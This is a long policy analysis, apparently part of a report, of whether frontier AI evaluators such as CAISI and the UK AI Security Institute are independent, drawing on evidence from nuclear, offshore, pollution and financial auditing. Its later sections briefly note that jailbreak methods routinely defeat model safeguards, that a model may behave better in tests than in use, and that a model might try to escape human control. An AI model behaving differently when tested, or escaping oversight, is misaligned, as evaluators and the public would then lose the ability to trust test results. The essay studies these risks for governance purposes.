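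In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the job of promoting the AI industry as well as testing its products. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while keeping it secure (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

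CAISI nevertheless kept testing, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were still taking part under updated terms.

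In the same announcement, NIST described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI. That role gives the centre a reason to stay on good terms with developers, who take part in its tests voluntarily and can withdraw.

The centre's leadership was unstable throughout this period. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. There was also a reasonable objection to Burns, since he would have been testing his former employer's models. But a government can favour some developers and be hostile to others, and a director it can dismiss at will may find it hard to treat them equally.

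Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months. Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason and said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over and was still acting head in November. By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an order that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is presumably the reason for the new name.

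### The instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. In it, he asked developers to give the government voluntary access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. He also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

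A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing the results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

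Cairncross may already have been helping to run the centre. Citing The Information, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that Lutnick had, six months earlier, invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to co-manage it. According to the article, the White House now planned to bring over three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to the two men.

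In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). All of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. The accounts differ on whether anyone has changed jobs, but they agree that people close to the president have gained authority over the centre. None describes any new protection for its findings.

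Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. No published evidence shows that anyone has altered them, but when an overseer stops publishing, outsiders can no longer find out. Renée Leon's request to drop a section on legality from the Australian Ombudsman's 2019 report came to light only because a later inquiry could compare the draft with the published text. That comparison is not possible for CAISI's unpublished assessments.

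### The security case and Senator Budd's reply

The administration has never publicly explained the pause in detail. The Journal linked it to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. These fears are reasonable. A precise account of what a model can do might tell a criminal which one to use, and publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it would help attackers. It is also harder for a developer to train its model to pass a secret test. On the planned staff move, a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

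Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted most of the security argument in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology (Budd, 2026). But he asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He wrote that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used its reports to warn businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

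Budd's letter matters politically because he could not easily be dismissed as an opponent of the administration or of AI. But it is a limited defence of independence. He argues for publication on the grounds of American competitiveness, and all his examples are reports on a Chinese rival, so a centre that published only the faults of foreign models would meet much of his request. He also leaves officials to decide how much can be published.

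Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. OpenAI had already urged the government to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer did not see federal testing as a threat.

### A framework the public could not read

The June order also required a framework for reviewing new models. The White House finished it by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and the thresholds for deciding which models to review are classified, but the framework itself is not. Security might therefore justify keeping the thresholds secret, but not the rest of the document.

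OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies proposed changes and that the White House presented the final version at a meeting in early August. Nobody could scan or photograph the text there, so the companies have since had to rely largely on memory. The final text has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release.

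Consulting developers about tests of their models is sensible because they know the models best. American agencies consult companies on most rules, but they normally also publish the proposal and the comments. Under this framework, outsiders can't see what the developers asked for or what they got. The Australian Ombudsman's 2017 outline was similar, in that the department under investigation could comment on it before anyone else knew about it.

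In September, over 25 groups from the left and the right asked the administration to publish the framework. Their letter, the Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), praised the administration's efforts but argued that the rules must be public. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that smaller developers and those that release open models had mostly not been invited to the preview. This fits Stigler's expectation that established firms obtain the regulation that suits them. However, the framework is voluntary and, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from August, does not cover open models, so the advantage here lies mostly in knowing the rules.

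Other critics disagreed about what should replace the secret framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", while Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted a civilian agency in charge (Fortune, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News.

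### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has much the same formal weaknesses. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for the government's plan to speed up the use of AI and attract investment in data centres. Ministers set the institute up in 2023 without an act of Parliament. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would turn it into an arm's-length body and make AI developers' voluntary commitments binding. He left the post in September 2025 without introducing a bill.

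Ministers have also changed what the institute examines. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it from the AI Safety Institute, turned its attention to security and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It signed another with OpenAI that July, covering possible investment in British data centres, wider use of AI in government, and more sharing of technical information with the institute. OpenAI thus became a prospective investor and supplier as well as a company whose models the government tests, so a harsh finding could embarrass the ministers who had announced the partnership.

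The institute has still published awkward findings. In May 2024 it reported that all five language models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get around their safeguards, but it did not name them. That November, the joint report named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that publicly available attack methods could routinely defeat its safeguards. The report cautioned that the testers had limited time and resources.

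Developers have also published some of the institute's findings. According to Transformer, OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses the institute found.

This record is good, but it does not yet include the hardest kind of case, in which the institute finds that a British minister has bought or promoted an unsafe system. Glenn's office failed in such a case in 2017, when an honest report would have condemned a programme that ministers were defending. The British institute also did not have to release the 2026 findings over a company's objection, because the developers published them in their own documents. It publishes only part of its work, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever held back a result for political reasons.

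It also still depends on developers' consent. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given it access to models before release, despite promises at an international summit five months earlier. Its access has improved considerably since, but a developer could still withdraw without breaking the law.

### Brussels and Canberra

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission's directorate for digital policy, has the powers that the American and British bodies lack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, inspect a model through a technical interface or its source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can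 formally alert the office to a dangerous model.

Yet the same office has units that promote European AI, and its directorate helps fund the large computing centres that European companies use to train models. The Commission, a political body with an industrial strategy and trade relations to consider, makes the final decision on a fine. The law gives the EU's testers secure access to evidence but no control over the decisions based on it.

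Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. It belongs to the industry department, which also wrote the National AI Plan, released a week later to encourage investment and wider use of AI. The institute tests models and advises regulators, but it has no power to demand a model or penalise a developer. After Robodebt, Australia strengthened its Ombudsman's right to search departments' records, but that right does not cover a private developer's computers.

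| Body | Parent | What the parent promotes | How the body gets access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US Commerce Department, through NIST | Economic growth and American AI | Developers' consent |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | AI investment and use in public services | Developers' consent |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | European AI research and computing | Legal powers under the AI Act |
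| Australian AI Safety Institute | Industry department | AI investment and adoption | Developers' consent |

### Three regulators that governments split

Governments have faced this conflict before in industries where failures killed people. In three well-known cases, they separated the regulator of a technology from the body that promoted it.

A 1954 law told the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and also to protect the public from accidents. In the mid-1960s the Commission had scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory update an earlier study of the worst conceivable reactor accident. Their draft estimates ran as high as 45,000 deaths. The Commission kept the work unpublished until 1973, when critics threatened to use freedom of information law. It had some reason to fear that people would misread the figure, which assumed an extreme chain of failures and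 did not measure how likely such an accident was, but it could have published the study with that explanation.

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 for more than one reason. At long hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the Commission's own experts disclosed doubts about safety that their superiors had set aside. After the oil embargo, Congress also wanted a new agency for energy research. It gave that agency the Commission's promotional work, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and specified that each should have adequate technical resources.

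Five years later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident concluded that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, and that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Kwak's theory would predict roughly this, since many of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission and brought its assumptions with them. Regulation became much stricter after the accident, but the industry also created its own inspection body, so it is hard to say how much of the later improvement in safety came from the regulator.

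The separation was also less secure than it looked. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to meet fixed deadlines for licensing reactors and to weigh the benefits of nuclear power in its decisions. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason.

The second case was the Minerals Management Service, which leased American waters to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in payments from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. The following month, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff at an inspection office in Louisiana had accepted gifts from companies. One inspector had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job there. A source also alleged that companies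 had filled in inspection forms in pencil for inspectors to trace over in ink. The inspector general found a few forms with both pencil and ink markings but could not establish fraud.

Within a month of the explosion, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the service split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. In January 2011, the national commission on the spill agreed that the pursuit of revenue had weakened oversight, but also blamed small budgets and inspectors' lack of training in deepwater drilling. It recommended that the safety agency have a director with a fixed term, protected from political pressure. The department created a separate safety bureau, but without that protection.

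In 2016, five years after the split, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in the bureau's investigations and enforcement. The split had removed the conflict over revenue, but the bureau was still using procedures from before the disaster.

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, an independent commission of the Japanese parliament found that the accident was "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's operator. Regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but had not made sure the problem was fixed.

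A second Japanese body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to double-check the agency's work from outside the ministry. Documents it released in 2012 showed that in the early 1990s it had asked power companies to explain, in writing, why plants did not need to prepare for a long power loss. In Australia, Michael Robinson of DHS had hoped to co-write an ombudsman's report, whereas in Japan the overseer itself asked for the text. The commission deferred to the power companies even though it sat outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

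Parliament replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. It also limited staff transfers back to ministries that promote nuclear power, and let the authority apply updated standards to old reactors. There is good evidence that these changes helped. Most of Japan's reactors stayed shut for years while the authority examined them, and in November 2024 it refused for the first time to let one restart, because of a possible active fault beneath it.

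The economy ministry regained some influence, however. In 2022, when former ministry officials held the top posts in the authority's secretariat, officials from the ministry and the secretariat met privately to discuss letting reactors run for longer than 60 years. In February 2023 the authority approved the change by four votes to one. The dissenting member, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new safety finding had prompted it.

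These cases cannot isolate the effect of separation, because each government made other changes at the same time, soon after a scandal or disaster. Still, the Japanese reform had the clearest effect, and it moved the regulator, strengthened its powers and limited staff from returning to the body that promoted the industry. The American offshore reform moved the inspectors but did little to improve their methods, and it achieved less. All three regulators could also forbid some activities. CAISI cannot forbid a release, so moving it out of the Commerce Department would not by itself change what a developer has to do.

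### What closeness brings

The best argument against separation is that a distant tester may know too little and be ignored. NIST's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from across government take part in the testing, and some know how foreign states attack computer networks. An evaluator that ministers saw as an adversary might lose this help, and developers might hesitate to give it models without safeguards.

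Influence is harder to secure. Transformer, whose main funder also supports AI safety groups, contrasts the British institute's standing in government with CAISI's. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the national cybersecurity agency. OpenAI and Anthropic have listed the British institute's findings in documents that include none from CAISI. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, whose findings could be classified and whose budget is much smaller. The Associated Press puts that budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts the ratio at nearly six to one because it also counts a federal loan.

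CAISI had little influence in June, when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called this a chaotic ban on their use by foreigners. Fall's office seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that the test results counted for little in the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Supporters of the new reporting line could reply that CAISI's lack of influence is why its staff should work nearer to the president. The change might bring them more money and prominence, as some people told the Associated Press.

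So far the American evidence for that view is weak. If Lutnick invited the two White House officials to co-manage the centre in April, they were already involved when it lost its right to publish, when the government ignored its tests, and when the White House left it off the list of agencies in a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. But a few months is too short to settle the matter, and the centre might have fared worse without the two officials.

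The argument also confuses working with intelligence agencies with giving up control over publication. To use classified knowledge, testers need clearances and a working relationship with the NSA, which Budd's letter supports. They don't need officials responsible for winning a race to decide what they publish. British testers work with intelligence specialists, and some of their results on American models still reach the public, while CAISI's staff assess such models without publishing the results. The security risk may well justify withholding details, but it cannot justify withholding everything.

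Britain's example is less reassuring about whether such an arrangement will last. When the British and American institutes published their joint reports in late 2024, both belonged to ministries that wanted AI to succeed, and neither had a legal right to publish. The American institute lost its freedom when officials issued an instruction, without any change in the law, and British ministers could do the same.

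## Which safeguards for auditors have been shown to work?

A two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives clearer evidence than the splitting of nuclear and offshore regulators. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and chose at random which industrial plants would get a more independent auditor (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

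### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The court added safeguards: auditors had to renew their certificate every two years, could lose it for false reporting, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently reporting some readings they had not taken.

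The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 240 kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
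- In the second year they paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, while the colleges reported 59 per cent. Nearly three quarters of those auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. A reading just under the limit cleared the plant without being low enough to raise suspicion.

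Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditors still understated their readings, since 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The fall came mainly from water pollutants and the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

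The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. It depends partly on very high readings at a few plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimated fall in pollution. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings are genuine, including the plants' records of earlier violations.

### Which part of the package worked?

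The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so the experiment supports them only as a package. However, several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant. This rules out the explanation that more honest firms volunteered. It also rules out higher income alone, since extra money would have helped firms' work under both systems.

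Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, but only at plants with assigned auditors, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But the researchers also reassigned auditors that year and used the first-year readings to show them how the scheme would measure accuracy, so these changes may explain part of the jump. The bonuses also cannot explain the whole effect, because reporting had already improved in the first season, before they began.

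The evidence for the repeat checks alone is more tentative. After the colleges had checked a plant that hired its own auditor, the audit firm reported more accurately at other plants that hired their own auditors. No result shows the separate effect of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that each safeguard depends on the others, because a plant that chooses its auditor will reward leniency even if someone checks a sample, and an assigned auditor who is paid too little will still skip the measurements.

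Gujarat has since adopted part of the package. Its regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. The auditors' work must also be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Companies could therefore end up choosing and paying their auditors again.

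### When customers choose their inspector

A fixed fee is little protection if the party under review can switch to another auditor. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private garages and other facilities in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, but garages could still compete for customers by passing cars that should have failed. Drivers were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car.

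Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, each new rival eliminated a little over one failure in a hundred. New garages were the most lenient. The state carried out nearly 7,000 garage inspections in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, but that evidently did not remove the incentive to be lenient.

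This evidence is observational, so districts with many garages may differ in other ways. Bennett and colleagues address this by looking at garages that test only their owners' fleets, such as those of utilities and city governments. Fleet garages have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect was also larger for cars whose test results were easier to manipulate.

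The effect of who pays is smaller in factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions by one auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations (about 5.9 instead of 6.5) when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand buying the goods did. The study compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the gap.

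Short and colleagues had no independent readings like those in Gujarat, so they could not tell how many violations the auditors missed. Some factories may really have had fewer problems in the years when they paid. The effect may have been modest because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays but cannot choose its auditor has less influence over the auditor than a Gujarati plant had.

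In the more extreme case of Robodebt, the client, DHS, paid PwC for a critical report but never took delivery of it.

### Inspecting the auditors

Publicly traded American companies choose and pay their own financial auditors. Congress kept this arrangement after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, but in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This nonprofit corporation decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects a selection of their audits and can fine the firms.

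The best evidence on these inspections exists because some countries refused to let the board inspect audit firms on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the inspections began, which suggests that investors had more confidence in the figures.

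Neither study measures the accuracy of audits as directly as a second pollution reading does. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, and investors can be wrong. But both results point in the same direction as the repeat checks in Gujarat, and they come from a field where auditors make difficult judgements.

Inspectors need to keep their choice of files secret. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by arriving unannounced, but Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

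### Does changing the auditor help?

Rotation is a popular remedy for auditors who grow too close to a client, and some evidence supports it. Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported 4 per cent fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied a rule in China that makes audit firms replace the partner in charge of a client, and found more corrections to the client's accounts in the old partner's last year and the new partner's first. A partner who expects a successor to review the files has a reason to correct mistakes before leaving.

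Replacing the whole firm has a worse record, because new auditors do not yet know the client's business and so miss things. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an American audit firm's work for a client, but found no sign that they became more common after a long relationship. In Italy, which has long required companies to change audit firms, Cameran and colleagues (2015) found lower-quality audits in the first three years after a change.

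Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation of audit firms when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress required companies to change the lead partner regularly but not the firm, which was a reasonable compromise on this evidence. Rotation does little if the client also chooses the replacement. In Gujarat, auditors were inventing readings even though a three-year limit was already in force.

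### When disclosure makes advice worse

Overseers often deal with a conflict of interest by declaring it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with students who estimated the value of coins in a jar. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who could study the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

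Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when estimators did not know about this conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They were less accurate than estimators who did not know, and their advisers earned more.

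Advisers may have exaggerated to compensate for the distrust they expected, or felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Either is plausible for a paid reviewer, but the students guessing at coins, unlike a reviewer, had no professional reputation to lose. Disclosure can also discourage conflicts that people are able to avoid. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often chose not to have one. The evidence therefore gives no reason to keep conflicts secret, but it does weigh against relying on disclosure to fix those that remain.

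### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City passed Local Law 144 two years after the city's task force on automated decisions reported. The law, in force since July 2023, applies to software that employers use in hiring and promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the employer or the software's maker, but one of them still chooses the auditor and pays for the audit.

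The main test is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the software.

Auditors have a lot of freedom in how they reach that number. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let them decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They may also exclude certain past periods if they disclose this. For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino collected audits done under the law and identified problems with the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the ratio itself. They work for a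 company that sells auditing software, but they were criticising rules that create demand for it.

Few employers published anything at first. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only software that replaces human judgement or carries great weight in the decision, and each employer judges whether its own software qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or has no software that the law covers.

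The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had trouble finding violations, especially when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

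The 17 are only potential violations, and the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Still, the Comptroller in effect rechecked the work of the city's inspectors, and the gap between their findings resembles the one in Gujarat. There is no good evidence yet on whether the law has made hiring fairer.

### Ranking the safeguards

The order below reflects how good the evidence is that a safeguard makes reviewers more truthful. It says nothing about cost or political difficulty.

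| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assigned reviewer, central payment and repeat checks together | Randomised field experiment | Large improvement; separate effects unknown |
| 2 | Public inspection of reviewers' work | Comparisons across countries and over time | Probably helps, even where the client still pays |
| 3 | Stopping the client from shopping for a reviewer | Vehicle tests, with fleet garages as a comparison | Probably helps |
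| 4 | Payment by someone other than the body under review | Factory audits | Probably helps a little by itself |
| 5 | Bonuses for accuracy | Change over time within the field experiment | Promising where accuracy is measurable |
| 6 | Rotation | Conflicting studies | May help for individuals; doubtful for whole firms |
| 7 | Compulsory published audits with weak enforcement | One city's law | Little sign of success |
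| 8 | Disclosure of a conflict that remains | Laboratory experiment | Can make advice worse |

Each of the top four safeguards makes it harder for the body under review to reward leniency or for the reviewer to hide it. On training, Short and colleagues found that factory audit teams recorded about one more violation for every seven additional courses their best-trained auditor had taken. Training is cheap and owners have little reason to resist it, but it doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to be lenient in order to win the next contract.

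### From pollution to law and AI

In Gujarat, two people could measure the same chimney with the same equipment within days of each other, and a large difference between their readings was hard to explain innocently. Legal questions can't be measured this way, so when a second lawyer disagrees with the first, the second may be the one who is wrong.

Repeat checks can still be useful if the second reviewer works without seeing the first one's answer. Several lawyers who examined Robodebt separately reached the same conclusion, so an independent opinion would probably have revealed the gap in Glenn's report. But bonuses for agreeing with a second reviewer would be dangerous, since a whole profession can share a mistake, as Dutch judges did for eight years in childcare benefits cases.

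Part of an automated system's performance is almost as measurable as pollution. For example, an auditor could have drawn a random sample of Robodebts, obtained the payslips and recalculated each debt. Glenn suggested that DHS test a sample, but under the Gujarat model an auditor whom DHS had neither chosen nor paid would have tested the sample.

AI evaluations are similarly mixed. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model completes a particular cyberattack, or of how easily users get around its safeguards. But there is no settled method, as Cotra noted, for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so a second team cannot repeat that measurement. Even good measurements can mislead when the subject is prepared for them. Auditors in Gujarat booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day. A model may likewise behave better in a test than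 in use.

Random assignment also suits a market with many reviewers. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms and hundreds of plants, while only a few organisations can evaluate frontier AI, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves in industries where checking is costly, information is sensitive and failures could harm many people, but they did not measure whether those audits were better.

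*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws on other industries to call for new ways of paying AI auditors and an oversight body modelled on the American accounting board. The evidence from accounting makes the oversight body a sensible proposal, although nobody has tried one in frontier AI.

Truthful reports will not be enough if nobody acts on them. In Gujarat, the regulator could already close plants or cut off their power.

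## What arrangement would keep frontier AI evaluators independent?

Glenn had legal powers over DHS, but frontier AI evaluators depend on the developer's agreement. The Robodebt papers are therefore a better guide to how a system owner softens a report than to what an evaluator can do about it.

### How far the comparison with Robodebt holds

An ombudsman usually judges whether decisions an agency has already made were lawful and reasonable. This can be hard, but the decisions and the law are there to examine. An evaluator has to predict how a model will behave once large numbers of people use it. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can produce different outputs, and that a system that passed a test last month may behave differently today. Without a settled standard, an evaluator and a developer can disagree in good faith about what a result means, and a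 developer that just dislikes the result can present its objection as one about method.

Glenn left out an answer that his own staff had given him, but an evaluator's main weakness is that it may never learn of a problem the developer's staff have found.

However, DHS and DSS tried to influence the Ombudsman in ways open to any system owner. Their officials commented on an early outline, suggested wording and interpreted a request for documents narrowly. Safeguards against these steps should work much the same for a company as for a department.

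Even statutory powers may not be enough when a private company holds the evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete data on time, and later audits suffered.

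### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage and nearly 50 co-authors published the most detailed proposal in January 2026. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Epoch AI, so some of the people proposing the audits would probably carry them out. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor took on trust.

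| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and reasoning, and a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
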